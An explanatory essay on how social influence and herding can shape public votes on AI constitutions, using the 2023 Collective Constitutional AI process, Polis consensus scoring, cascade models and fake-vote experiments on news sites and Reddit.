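# Social influence and herding when the public votes on rules for AI

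## How the public votes on rules for AI, and how other people's opinions reach the voter

An AI constitution is a written list of principles that a developer uses to train an AI model or guide its behaviour. One principle might favour the more honest of two responses, and another might favour the response less likely to help someone break the law. Developers' staff have usually written these lists, but in the past few years some companies and civic groups have asked the public to propose rules and vote on those proposed by others.

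The organisers of a public vote on rules for AI want to learn what people prefer, but participants usually see other people's opinions before giving their own. Learning what others think can change a participant's answer, which is called social influence. Herding is social influence that moves answers towards those already given. Neither is necessarily bad, since a voter may change an answer after learning of a real problem from somebody else's proposal. But the recorded preferences then depend partly on how the organisers designed the vote.

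These votes vary in size and purpose. In Taiwan, the civic platform vTaiwan collected online votes on AI regulation from 104 people by 17 December 2024 and used the results to guide a workshop of 44 people in Taipei three days later (*Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, 2025). OpenAI has gathered preferences from a crowd and turned some of them into proposed changes to its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The Collective Constitutional AI process of 2023 went further by training a language model on rules that about a thousand Americans had proposed and voted on. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran it with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which works on public input into AI. The process is unusually useful to study because the team published the votes, the code and a long list of its own judgement calls.

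### From 1,002 participants to 75 principles

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 US adults as a representative sample by age, gender, income and geography. The team admitted only people who said they had recently read news about generative AI and had discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without that screen had drawn spam and off-topic entries. So participants had probably heard some other people's views on AI before they voted.

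Anthropic and CIP, the conveners (the organisations that set up and moderate a public vote), opened with 21 seed statements. These were short proposed rules that gave the first participants something to vote on and showed them what a usable entry looked like. Seven drew on Anthropic's existing constitution. Some of the others deliberately opposed each other, such as one that put the common good above individual preferences and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) lists both among the statements that later failed because participants split over them.

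Participants voted agree, disagree or pass on statements, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They submitted 1,127. CIP alone moderated these, using criteria set in advance, and kept 275. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant entries, and requests that changing the constitution could not fulfil, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity. The moderators rewrote some entries instead of deleting them, such as changing "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users."

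Participants cast 38,252 votes. Huang and colleagues give an average of 34 per person, but 38,252 divided by 1,002 is about 38, probably because their average includes people whom the team later excluded as invalid. The two groups of voters in the published figure have 708 and 386 members, 1,094 in total, and Anthropic notes that its version of the figure uses the raw data. On either count, each person voted on a small part of the list. The team collected about 14% of the 275,550 votes that 1,002 people would have cast if they had all voted on all 275 statements.

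Software then grouped participants who voted similarly, producing two opinion groups, and the team scored each statement by how widely both groups agreed with it. The team kept the highest-scoring statements, merged those that repeated an idea, and reworded the results as instructions for Anthropic's training method, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". During training, a grader model compares two possible responses and picks the one that better fits such a principle. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* prints the finished list of 75 principles beside the company's own list of 58. The two lists share roughly half their ideas. A model trained on the public list showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's list on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and did about as well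 at mathematics and language understanding.

### What a Polis participant sees

The conveners ran the vote on a modified version of Polis, open-source software first developed in 2012 and since adopted by governments, activists and researchers. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, class it as a wiki survey, a survey whose items come partly from the people who answer it. By their three criteria, Polis is greedy, because participants may cast as many votes as they like; collaborative, because participants' statements define what the conversation is about; and adaptive, because earlier votes affect which statements the software shows next.

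All Our Ideas, another wiki survey, shows participants two statements at a time and asks which they prefer. Anthropic built a prototype on it but dropped the idea just before launch. Polis participants can agree with every statement, but All Our Ideas makes people choose between two rules even when they like both, so it records their priorities.

*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) describes the standard Polis screen. A card shows one statement, three responses (agree, disagree, and pass or unsure) and the number of statements remaining. Participants can enter a new statement of up to 140 characters in a box below. The card doesn't show a tally of votes or let participants reply to one another.

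Conveners may add a visualization of the results so far. A simple version lists a few divisive statements and a few widely accepted ones, with a ring chart of the votes on each. A fuller version maps the participants and outlines the opinion groups. On this map, according to Hypha's *Listening at Scale with Polis*, a blue dot represents the user. It moves after every vote and gradually settles inside one of several grey shapes, which the user can click to see the statements that group's members share. *Configuration Scenarios*, guidance from the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, recommends turning the visualization off if the convener worries that live results will affect votes.

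It is unclear whether the 2023 participants saw any such results. The appendix to *Collective Constitutional AI* reproduces the instructions and the voting box, and the description of that screenshot mentions text and the three responses, but no counts, charts or groups. The only change to Polis that the team describes concerns when participants could write statements. Participants more likely saw no results while voting, but the screenshot may not show everything they saw. Citing this vote as an example of independent judgement or of herding therefore assumes something the paper leaves open.

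Participants did get one social cue. The team told them twice in the instructions that the rules came from "people like you". That was not true of the 21 seed rules, which the organisers had written.

### Group-aware consensus

To find opinion groups, Polis codes each agree vote as +1, each disagree as −1 and each pass as 0, fills in missing votes with the average vote on the statement, and reduces the votes to a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike sit close together. It then tries dividing the map into two to five clusters and keeps the number that separates people best. Because it never tries a single cluster, two is the smallest number it can select, and Gelauff found two groups in 85 of 114 Polis conversations. The two groups found in 2023 are therefore weak evidence that the public really falls into two camps.

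Group-aware consensus, the score that decided which statements entered the constitution, is the product across opinion groups of the estimated probability that a member agrees with the statement:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g\in G}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

Here *s* is the statement and *G* is the set of groups. Polis estimates each probability as the number of agree votes plus one, divided by the total number of votes plus two, so a statement with no votes starts at one half in every group. Passes count toward the total, so a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

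The lowest-scoring statements that made the 2023 constitution had a score of about 0.723. With two groups, that works out as follows:

| Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | Product | Reaches 0.723? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 0.7225 | No |
| 86% | 86% | 0.7396 | Yes |
| 95% | 70% | 0.6650 | No |
| 100% | 73% | 0.7300 | Yes |

If group A is nearly twice the size of group B, as it was in 2023, a statement with 95% agreement in A and 70% in B has the support of about 86% of all voters. A statement with 86% agreement in both groups has the same overall support, but only this second statement passes. The measure is meant to let a small group keep a rule off the list even when a large one is nearly unanimous. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* cautions that scores can vary significantly depending on how the software draws the groups. Scores also tend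 to fall as the number of groups rises. With five groups, as in the vTaiwan vote, 85% agreement in each gives a score of only 0.44.

The 2023 cut-off was also close to the median statement's score of 0.70, which corresponds to about 84% agreement in both groups, compared with 85% at the cut-off. Each statement drew roughly 139 votes on average, of which the smaller group would have supplied about 50. If one member of that group had switched from pass to agree, the group's agreement would have risen by two percentage points, enough to lift a statement with 85% agreement in both groups above the cut-off.

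The team counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution. To keep the two lists comparable for training, it went down the ranking of public statements until they had supplied 95 ideas too, and the score at that point, 0.723, became the cut-off. Because the cut-off followed rank, influence that lifted every statement equally would have changed little. If seeing other people's approval had raised agreement by two points in both groups on every statement, the score at the cut-off would have risen too, and nearly the same statements would have made the list. There could have been small differences because adding two points helps a statement slightly more when the groups differ over it. If the team had instead used a fixed cut-off of 0.723, the same two points would have been enough to put the median statement on the list.

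Uneven influence changes the result. Suppose a statement has 84% agreement in both groups, for a score of 0.7056, and gains three percentage points in each because its first voters happened to like it and later voters could see that they did. Its score rises to 0.7569, so it enters the constitution and can displace a statement about which nobody changed their mind. The average shift in agreement across a vote is therefore a poor guide to whether influence altered the rules, because that depends on which statements gained more than their neighbours in the ranking.

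### Four routes to the voter

Other people's opinions can reach a voter through counts and rankings, group labels, the selection and order of statements, and other people's words.

Counts and rankings are the most familiar ways that other people's opinions reach the voter. A running count shows the votes cast so far on a statement, and a ranking puts the most popular statements at the top. Voters can learn from either how many people approve, but not why. Group labels also show who approves, as on the Polis map. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups*, a goal of the software is for participants to understand themselves in relation to the other opinions in the conversation. A voter who learns that their own group supports a rule may have a different reason to go along with it than one who learns only that 80% of voters support it.

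The selection and order of statements can matter even when voters see no results. Moderators first narrow the pool, and Polis then picks each statement at random, with unequal weights that depend partly on earlier votes. In the 2023 process, 275 statements survived moderation, and a participant could finish after voting on 40. Moderators and earlier voters could therefore together shape which statements a later voter considered, without that voter learning anyone's opinion of them.

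Other people's words include reasons, arguments in a discussion, and the statements being voted on, so no Polis vote can exclude them completely. Discussion exposes voters to more of them. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) reports that participants' perspectives shifted by as much as 20.5% on some questions after they deliberated about AI chatbots. They had also talked to experts, so the figure does not isolate the effect of fellow participants. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 people help divide an AI safety budget. Participants changed their views more when they joined a discussion themselves than when an AI agent spoke for them. The others in the discussion were AI agents playing the part of people, so the study does not show how much human discussants would have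 changed participants' views.

Other people's opinions often reach a voter by several routes at once, and separating them takes care. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Endorsement Without New Evidence*, tried to do so using 198,275 votes from Wikipedia's administrator elections, where voters can see both the earlier votes and the reasons written for them. Later voters gave thinner reasons, often little more than a note that they agreed with someone above. If the visible count were responsible, reasons should have been thinnest in the most lopsided elections, and they were not. Once the analysis accounted for the amount of text already on the page, how late a person voted no longer predicted a thin reason. The accumulated text therefore explains the pattern better than the count does. The study is observational and measures the substance of written reasons, so it cannot show that anyone voted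 differently. It also may not apply to Polis, where voters do not write reasons. For votes on AI rules, it is mainly a caution against assuming that a visible count causes every pattern that appears alongside it.

Influence by any of these routes can alter the record in two ways. It can change someone's answer, so that they vote differently on a statement than they would have alone. It can also change exposure, where everyone would answer each statement as before, but the software shows them different statements or shows some statements to far more people than others.

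Exposure alone can decide whether a statement becomes a rule for the AI. Imagine two statements that each have the support of 87.5% of voters in both opinion groups. Polis has shown one of them to 56 people in each group, of whom 49 agreed, and the other to 16 people in each group, of whom 14 agreed. Adding one to the agreements and two to the total gives estimated probabilities of 50/58 and 15/18, and the scores are 0.743 and 0.694. At a cut-off of 0.723, only the widely shown statement becomes a rule. A convener who asked all these voters the same questions again, in private, would get the same answers and find no sign of influence.

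## Deciding whether the vote should record independent or informed opinion

A convener has to decide what the vote is for before deciding what voters may see. Suppose a participant agrees that an AI should never discuss doses of medicine, then reads a nurse's statement that people look up doses to avoid taking too much, and changes her vote to disagree. The recorded vote is the same whatever the convener's purpose, but it is a poor measure of what the public thinks without prompting and a good measure of what people think once they have heard the main objections.

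Independent opinion is what people answer when they have learned nothing from the other participants, and informed opinion is what they answer after hearing facts and arguments. Organizers have to choose between them early, because once a voter has seen what others think, nobody can recover the answer she would have given alone. The 2023 process that produced Anthropic's public constitution fell between the two, since it admitted only people who had already talked about generative AI with friends or family.

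### Why people follow others

Some people change their votes for worse reasons than the nurse's argument. Psychologists distinguish informational influence, where people take others' answers as evidence about the right one, from normative influence, where they go along to win approval or avoid disapproval. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, explains that informational influence changes what people believe, while normative influence may change only what they are willing to say. In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard compared the two using a version of Solomon Asch's experiment, in which people gave obviously false answers after seeing everyone else disagree with them. Participants conformed significantly less when they exchanged answers anonymously than when they could see one another, but they still conformed.

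People also copy others to save effort. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes an earlier model by the economist John Conlisk, in which some people work out the best choice and others imitate them, saving effort but making worse decisions. A participant who faces dozens of statements about AI, and gains nothing personally from judging each one well, has an obvious reason to imitate.

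Voters follow the crowd for different reasons, which need different remedies. Those who want approval will probably answer differently in private, so anonymity helps. Those who want to save effort will probably answer differently when the list is shorter. Neither remedy will have much effect on voters who believe that others know something they don't.

The two aims conflict over that last voter. A vote cast to please others or to get through the list faster is a poor record of opinion under either aim. But a vote that changed because the voter took other people's views as evidence is an error under the independent aim and may be a success under the informed one. It isn't always a success, because a crowd of people who all treat one another's votes as evidence can end up badly wrong even if they all reason correctly.

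### How a whole crowd can follow two people

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch modeled what they call an informational cascade, which begins when a person's best choice, given what earlier people did, no longer depends on that person's own information. Cascades occur in the model even though nobody is lazy or wants to fit in.

The example in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) can be put in terms of a vote. Suppose a proposed rule is equally likely at the outset to reduce harm or not, and everyone wants it only if it does. Each voter has a private hunch that is right 60% of the time. They vote one after another and can see all the earlier votes, but not the hunches behind them. The paper calls the first three people Ann, Bob and Carol.

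Ann has only her hunch, so she follows it. Bob can work out Ann's hunch from her vote. If his own matches it, he votes as she did. If it doesn't, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. When the rule does work, so that "agree" is the right vote, the possibilities are:

| Ann's hunch | Bob's hunch | Bob's vote | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Agree | 0.36 | Correct cascade |
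| Right | Wrong | Agree, by coin toss | 0.12 | Correct cascade |
| Right | Wrong | Disagree, by coin toss | 0.12 | No cascade yet |
| Wrong | Right | Agree, by coin toss | 0.12 | No cascade yet |
| Wrong | Right | Disagree, by coin toss | 0.12 | Wrong cascade |
| Wrong | Wrong | Disagree | 0.16 | Wrong cascade |

Suppose Ann and Bob both disagree with the rule, and Carol's hunch favours it. Her hunch cancels Ann's, which leaves Bob's vote. Bob might have tossed a coin, but more likely his hunch was against the rule too, so Carol does best to disagree. She would also have disagreed if her hunch had been against the rule. The next voter, Dan, knows this, so he learns nothing from Carol's vote and faces the same choice she did. He disagrees whatever his hunch, and so does everyone after him. If Ann and Bob had split, their votes would have cancelled out and Carol would have followed her own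 hunch, as Ann did.

After two people, then, a correct cascade has started with probability 0.48, a wrong one with probability 0.28, and none with probability 0.24. With hunches that are right with probability *p*, the general expressions are

$$\text{correct}=\frac{p(p+1)}{2},\qquad \text{wrong}=\frac{(1-p)(2-p)}{2},\qquad \text{none}=p(1-p).$$

Each later pair of voters faces the same odds, so the chance that no cascade has started after ten people is 0.24 to the fifth power, or less than one in a thousand. Of the cascades that start, 0.28/(0.48 + 0.28), or about 37%, are wrong. Even when hunches are right 80% of the time, one cascade in seven is wrong.

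The crowd therefore settles on the right answer about 63% of the time, hardly better than Ann on her own. If 101 people with the same hunches voted without seeing one another's votes, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. A convener looking at a thousand votes in a cascade would see near-unanimity that rests on the hunches of two people. A small amount of new public information can outweigh those two hunches and reverse the consensus.

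Even with the votes visible, the crowd in the same model would eventually get the answer right if later voters could also see earlier voters' hunches, because the information would keep accumulating. That is a reason to treat showing arguments differently from showing vote totals, though written arguments are much messier than hunches in a model, and people can copy them too.

Experiments give some support to the model's oddest implication, that individual voters can do slightly better while the majority does worse. In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, Frey and van de Rijt (2020) had people choose between two answers either independently or in sequence. In one March 2017 session, reported in the appendix, the majority was right on 17 of 25 questions under social influence and on 24 when people voted independently. Independent majorities did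 better in every session but one, which was a tie. Yet seeing others' answers improved the average accuracy of individual votes. The European University Institute's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* describes an online follow-up in which 100 people answered each question. Later voters eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but if the first few people got a hard question wrong, the majority stayed wrong.

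Real people are probably more stubborn than Carol and Dan. In *Social influence and the collective dynamics of opinion formation* (Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues, 2013), 59 people saw another participant's answer to a general knowledge question. They kept their own answer in 53% of cases, compromised in 43% and adopted the other answer in 4%. But they saw one stranger's numerical estimate rather than a majority's view, and a voter who can only agree, disagree or pass has little room to compromise. I would therefore not use the 4% to estimate how many votes a visible majority would change.

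### The dispute over the wisdom of crowds

Cascades do the most damage when people vote sequentially on two options. Other researchers have studied what happens when everyone first answers alone, then sees other people's answers and revises. They have mostly used numerical estimates, where the average of many guesses is often closer to the truth than most of the individual guesses. Researchers disagree about whether social influence harms this "wisdom of crowds".

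Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked each group six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Each student answered each question five times. Between rounds, students saw either nothing, the group's average, or everyone's estimates, depending on the question. The team paid them for accuracy, not for agreeing with one another.

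When students saw others' estimates, their answers became much more similar, but the error of the group's collective estimate did not fall significantly. The truth also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range of answers, so the group would have been more likely to mislead someone who consulted it. The students nevertheless became more confident.

Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, objected that individual students had in fact become more accurate. Both sides were right, for a reason that a simple identity makes clear. If *n* people give estimates *x*ᵢ with average *x̄*, and the truth is *T*, then

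$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-T)^2}_{\text{average individual error}}=\underbrace{(\bar{x}-T)^2}_{\text{collective error}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}_{\text{diversity}}.$$

Suppose the truth is 120 and three people guess 80, 100 and 150. Their average is 110, so the squared error of the group's estimate is 100, while the average squared error of the individual guesses is about 967. If all three see the average and adopt it, each person's guess becomes more accurate and the average individual error falls to 100. The group's estimate is still 110, so whoever asked them gains nothing. Rauhut (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, called the result "collective tunnel vision".

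In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) raised the more serious challenge by finding that the collective estimate itself could improve. They recruited 1,360 people and placed most of them in networks of 40. In the 13 decentralised networks, each person saw the average answer of four others. In the 13 centralised ones, everyone else was connected only to one person in the middle. Another eight groups of 40 revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. Participants again estimated quantities, such as the number of candies in a jar, and were paid for accuracy.

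The average error of the decentralised groups' mean estimate fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations, and it fell in 12 of the 13 networks. In the control groups it barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.68. The decentralised groups improved even though the spread of their answers shrank by 43%. In the centralised networks, the change in error depended on the central person's answer. Error fell from 0.56 to 0.32 when that answer pulled the group towards the truth, and rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it pulled the group away.

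Becker and colleagues attribute the improvement to differences in how much people revised their answers. Those with more accurate first answers revised them less, even after allowing for how far their answers were from their neighbours', so the average moved towards the better-informed. Becker also argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect this kind of improvement, which is plausible because Lorenz and colleagues report a slight fall in collective error. But the mechanism may not work elsewhere. Moussaïd and colleagues found that confidence was a poor guide to accuracy except at the very top of their scale, and that people deferred mainly to those more confident than themselves.

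Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants to see why the findings conflicted. The effect of a few people having extra influence depended on how the first guesses were distributed. When a few guesses were wildly high, concentrated influence tended to help, because it reduced the effect of those outliers on the average. When the guesses were more evenly spread, equal influence did better. So neither "influence destroys the wisdom of crowds" nor "decentralised influence improves it" seems to hold as a general rule, even for a task as simple as counting candies.

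### Rules that have no correct answer

All of these experiments measured error against a known truth. A vote on AI rules also involves factual questions, even if nobody knows the answers yet. For example, voters who pool what they know could better judge whether refusing to discuss medicine doses would prevent more harm than it causes. But two of the seed statements in the 2023 process set the common good against individual liberty. Participants could agree about every consequence of those rules and still vote differently because they wanted different things.

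For that part of the vote, *T* in the identity above doesn't exist, so there is no way to say whether a crowd has become wiser. Diversity can still be measured, but its meaning changes. The spread of guesses about Swiss murders is all error because there is only one correct number, while the spread of votes about liberty may be what the convener set out to record. If participants converge, the convener may have lost information about what people want without any gain in accuracy.

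The benefits of social influence that Becker and colleagues found are less likely to carry over to a public vote on AI rules than the harms Lorenz and colleagues found. Becker's groups improved because accurate people held firm. When a question has no correct answer, holding firm just gives stubborn people more influence. A public vote that displays running results is also not much like a decentralised network. Everyone who votes later can see the effect of the first votes, but no voter sees the effect of the last ones, so early voters have some of the influence of a person at the centre of a network.

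Convergence also matters more in a Polis vote than in an ordinary poll, because group-aware consensus favors statements that every group agrees with. If dissenters went along with the majority on one statement but not on competing ones, their deference could add that rule to the constitution.

Lorenz and colleagues presumed, but did not test, that people are easier to sway when there is no right answer. The nearest experiment on matters of taste is *An experimental study of opinion influenceability* by Grabowicz, Romero-Ferrero and colleagues (2015). They had two sets of 700 people watch YouTube videos, seven per set, and secretly changed which comments appeared underneath. The probability that a viewer liked a video was about 0.2 higher after reading mostly positive comments than after reading mostly negative ones, though some viewers moved against the comments. Viewers who read more comments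 were slightly harder to influence, which fits the idea that people follow others to save effort, but the correlation was only −0.08.

That is a large effect for these votes, where a few percentage points can decide whether a statement becomes a rule. I would expect a smaller effect for rules on subjects where people already have firm views, such as liberty, and perhaps a similar one for rules on unfamiliar subjects. But liking a short video commits nobody to anything. Comments also convey both reasons and approval, so the experiment cannot show which of the two caused the effect.

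### When a changed vote is a distortion

One argument for recording independent opinion is that it keeps the sample representative. A sample of a thousand people is useful because it stands in for millions who will never see the vote, and if taking part changes the sample's opinions, it no longer shows what those millions think. Independent voting also counts each person's opinion once, whereas a voter who defers to the majority in effect counts the majority's opinions again. It is also harder to manipulate, because an organised group can't sway later voters by voting early if those voters aren't shown earlier votes.

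The strongest argument against trying to record independent opinion is that there may be little of it. Many people have never considered how an AI should handle a question about medicine, and their first reaction to a one-line statement may reflect its wording more than what they want. Separating participants from one another also doesn't make them independent of the news they have all read. If the same alarming story has misled most of them, their errors will not cancel out, even if the convener carefully hides the results.

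Deliberative democrats, who think public decisions should rest on an exchange of reasons, conclude that the convener should record what people think after that exchange. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, apply a version of this view to AI. They want powerful AI systems to follow people's "final deliberate judgment" about the future, an idea they take from Thomas Hobbes, who defined the will as the last appetite or aversion before a person acts. This view is attractive because few people would want an AI to follow a rule that they would have dropped after talking with the nurse for five minutes.

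But a judgement isn't considered just because it is the last one a voter forms before acting. A voter who glances at a running count and presses "agree" has also acted on a last inclination. The word "deliberate" has to exclude that case, and discussion alone doesn't guarantee that it will, because participants pick up one another's confidence and approval along with their reasons. The convener also gains power by choosing what participants hear. And the result describes a public that has been through the process, whereas the public that will live with the AI has not. Deliberative polls on AI, in which participants discuss the issues before answering, face this objection however well their organisers run them.

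A more useful test than independence or deliberation is whether voters would stand by a changed vote after learning what changed it. The participant who heard from the nurse probably would, but someone who followed a large majority and then learned that it had formed behind two early voters probably would not. The test also allows that a visible count can sometimes be a legitimate influence. A person may sincerely prefer to live under rules that most other people accept, and may stand by a vote cast for that reason. Such a vote counts other people's preferences twice, which a convener could avoid by asking separately whether people favour a rule and whether they could accept it if most others did.

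The test can be hard to apply because people are not always good judges of why they changed their minds. A convener who is unsure which aim to serve can ask for a private vote first, then show information or open a discussion, and then ask again. Some experimental evidence supports voting privately first. Frey and van de Rijt argue that social information does harm instead of good when people do not first vote independently, although their evidence comes from questions with right answers. Voting twice also takes up participants' attention. The 2023 participants cast about 38 votes each on a list of 275 statements, and if half of those had been second votes, each person would have covered only about 19 statements. The convener should also announce beforehand which vote will decide the rules, so that the organisers cannot choose the result they prefer afterwards.

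## Showing or hiding the running vote count

A convener who wants people to vote privately first has to hide the running count for at least part of the vote. However, people may distrust a result when they cannot see how it came about. Whether to hide the count depends partly on how strongly it sways voters, which researchers have measured by adding false votes to live websites and recording what real users did next.

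The test works only if the added votes are random. When a comment with ten upvotes gets an eleventh, the reader may have followed the crowd or may just have liked a good comment. A vote that researchers add at random is unrelated to the comment's quality, so if comments with an added vote end up with higher scores than those without one, the added vote caused the difference.

### A single false upvote

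*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports the best-known of these experiments, run on a news site where users vote one another's comments up or down. The researchers cannot name the site for legal reasons, but Aral told MIT News that it is similar to Reddit. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. The team gave 4,049 of them a false upvote when they were posted, gave 1,942 a false downvote, and left the other 95,290 alone for comparison.

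The first person to view a comment with a false upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first person to view a comment with no false vote. This increase is relative, so if five in every hundred readers would normally have upvoted a comment, the false upvote would raise that number to between six and seven.

The effect also lasted. Comments with a false upvote finished with scores 25% higher on average. Aral gives the site's mean score as 1.9 in *The Problem With Online Ratings* (MIT Sloan Management Review), so the gain was a little under half a vote per comment. The gain must exclude the false vote, which alone would have added a whole point. Comments with a false upvote were also 30% more likely than untreated ones to reach a score of 10, which is high for a site with that average.

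This is cumulative advantage, a process in which early support attracts later support. An occasional reader adds a real upvote because of the false one, the next reader sees a higher score, and the lead can grow. Aral points out that deleting a fake rating leaves behind the real ratings it attracted. A convener who finds fake accounts after a vote with a visible count has the same problem. She can delete the fake votes, but she can't tell which of the remaining votes were influenced by them.

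False downvotes had no such lasting effect. Readers who saw one were more likely to add another downvote, but their chance of adding an upvote rose even more, apparently because they thought the comment had been treated unfairly. The two reactions cancelled out, and these comments finished with about the same average score as comments that had received no false vote. Users could mark one another as friends on this site, and a commenter's friends were especially quick to upvote a comment after a false downvote. The sociologist Duncan Watts suggested to MIT News that the difference between upvotes and downvotes would be easier to explain if the site's users were generally inclined to be positive, in which case it might not appear elsewhere.

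The effect of a false upvote also varied by topic. The team found it under politics, culture and society, and business, but not under economics, IT, fun or general news. A vote on AI rules could span both groups, since a rule about political speech is closer to politics and a rule about writing code is closer to IT. A visible count could therefore raise support for some rules more than others. But the 4,049 comments average fewer than 600 per topic, so the team may have missed real effects in some topics. Nobody has explained the pattern, though Matthew Jackson, an economist at Stanford, asked whether it was related to how subjective or emotional a topic is.

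### More votes or different votes

A higher score doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. Suppose ten readers vote on a comment, eight up and two down, for a score of 6. If a false upvote draws attention to the comment and brings in 25% more voters with the same mix of opinions, the expected result is ten up and 2.5 down, for a score of 7.5, which is also 25% higher.

This difference is crucial for a vote on AI rules because group-aware consensus depends on shares of agreement. Extra votes in the same proportions barely change a statement's score unless it has few votes, but changed votes can put it on the list.

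The team could separate the two because it observed the same users many times, and each user who saw a comment could upvote it, downvote it or ignore it. The team could therefore measure how often people voted on the comments they saw and what share of their votes were upvotes. If false upvotes had only attracted people who like most things, the mix of voters would have changed, but each type of user would have been as positive as before.

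Taylor, in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports little evidence that the mix of voters changed. The false votes brought in more voters, but not of any particular type that the team could identify, and the share of upvotes rose within subgroups of users. Taylor concludes that changed opinion is "at least one significant component" of the effect. Aral writes more strongly that negative raters were becoming positive raters. Taylor's wording is safer because nobody can observe how the same person would have voted on the same comment without the false vote. The analysis has to compare similar users, who may differ in ways it doesn't account for.

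### What happened on Reddit

In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) repeated the test on a larger scale and got a different pattern. Between September 2013 and January 2014, their software selected a new Reddit post every two minutes and randomly upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone. It cast each vote after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later the software recorded the final score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote. They ran a parallel experiment on comments.

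| Experiment | False upvotes | Change in average final score | False downvotes | Change in average final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues, comments | 4,049 | +25% | 1,942 | No lasting change |
| Glenski and Weninger, posts | 30,998 | +11% | 30,796 | −5% |
| Glenski and Weninger, comments | 35,704 | No significant change | 31,830 | −37% |

On comments, the Reddit result is nearly the reverse of the earlier one. But a few high scores can skew the averages, because most posts finished with a score of 2 or less while a few reached the thousands. When Glenski and Weninger used rank-based tests, they did find a difference between upvoted and untreated comments, so a false upvote probably had some effect on comments, but too little to show up in the average. The effects also varied by community. Among the 500 busiest sections of the site, only about a fifth showed a significant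 effect of upvotes on posts, and about a fifth showed a significant effect of downvotes.

The two sites displayed comments differently, which probably explains much of the conflict. On the site that Muchnik and colleagues used, newer comments came first whatever their score, so a false vote could change what readers thought of a comment but not where it appeared. Reddit sorts by score, and Glenski and Weninger believe that upvoted posts did better largely because more people saw them. They also suggest that in a long thread, where Reddit displays only the top 200 comments by default, a single downvote could remove a comment from view. Readers who never saw the comment couldn't correct an unfair downvote.

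The 2013 experiment is therefore the better guide to the effect of a visible count by itself, and the Reddit experiments show what can happen when a site also sorts by popularity. *Effects of social influence in peer online recommendation* found that displayed recommendation counts affected what people recommended even after accounting for the items' quality and position, so sorting doesn't account for all of the influence. That experiment ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

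Timing mattered for Reddit comments but much less for posts. A false upvote had a detectable effect on a comment when it arrived within half an hour but not after an hour, possibly because an extra vote stands out only while there are few others. Reddit seems to have had early votes in mind in 2013, when it let moderators hide the scores of new comments for a set time to reduce bandwagon voting.

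Two comparisons bear more directly on hiding a count, but neither was randomised. Glenski and Weninger describe a study by Fang Wu and Bernardo Huberman of two online platforms, one that displayed earlier ratings before people voted and one that hid them until afterwards. Opinions followed regular patterns where the ratings were hidden, but tended to end up either neutral or at an extreme where people could see them. Aral discusses a smaller study in which 66 students rated a music CD without seeing anyone else's rating. Their scores formed a bell curve, while Amazon's ratings of the same CD were mostly five stars. In both comparisons, the two groups consisted of different people as well as seeing different displays. Amazon's reviewers, for example, had mostly chosen to buy the CD, and buyers tend to like what they buy.

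A convener can't find out whether the count affected participants just by asking them. Glenski and Weninger cite a survey in which Reddit users said other people's votes had little effect on their own.

### When most people are on the other side

People sometimes go along with a majority even on moral or political questions, where they may have more reason to resist than when upvoting a comment. In 2013 Payel Kundu and Denise Cummins adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiment to moral dilemmas, with actors posing as fellow participants. People judged an action more acceptable when the actors approved of it and less acceptable when the actors objected. But they gave their answers in company, where disagreeing can be awkward, so they were under more pressure than a voter looking at a vote count on a screen.

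Reasons may matter more than popularity when a question has no right answer. In *An experimental study of the influence of anonymous information on social media* (2025), people chose the best description of an inkblot and later chose again after seeing comments in favour of a popular one. The comments' influence depended mainly on their number and quality. This fits the Wikipedia elections described earlier, where the text on the page explained voters' behaviour better than the vote count did.

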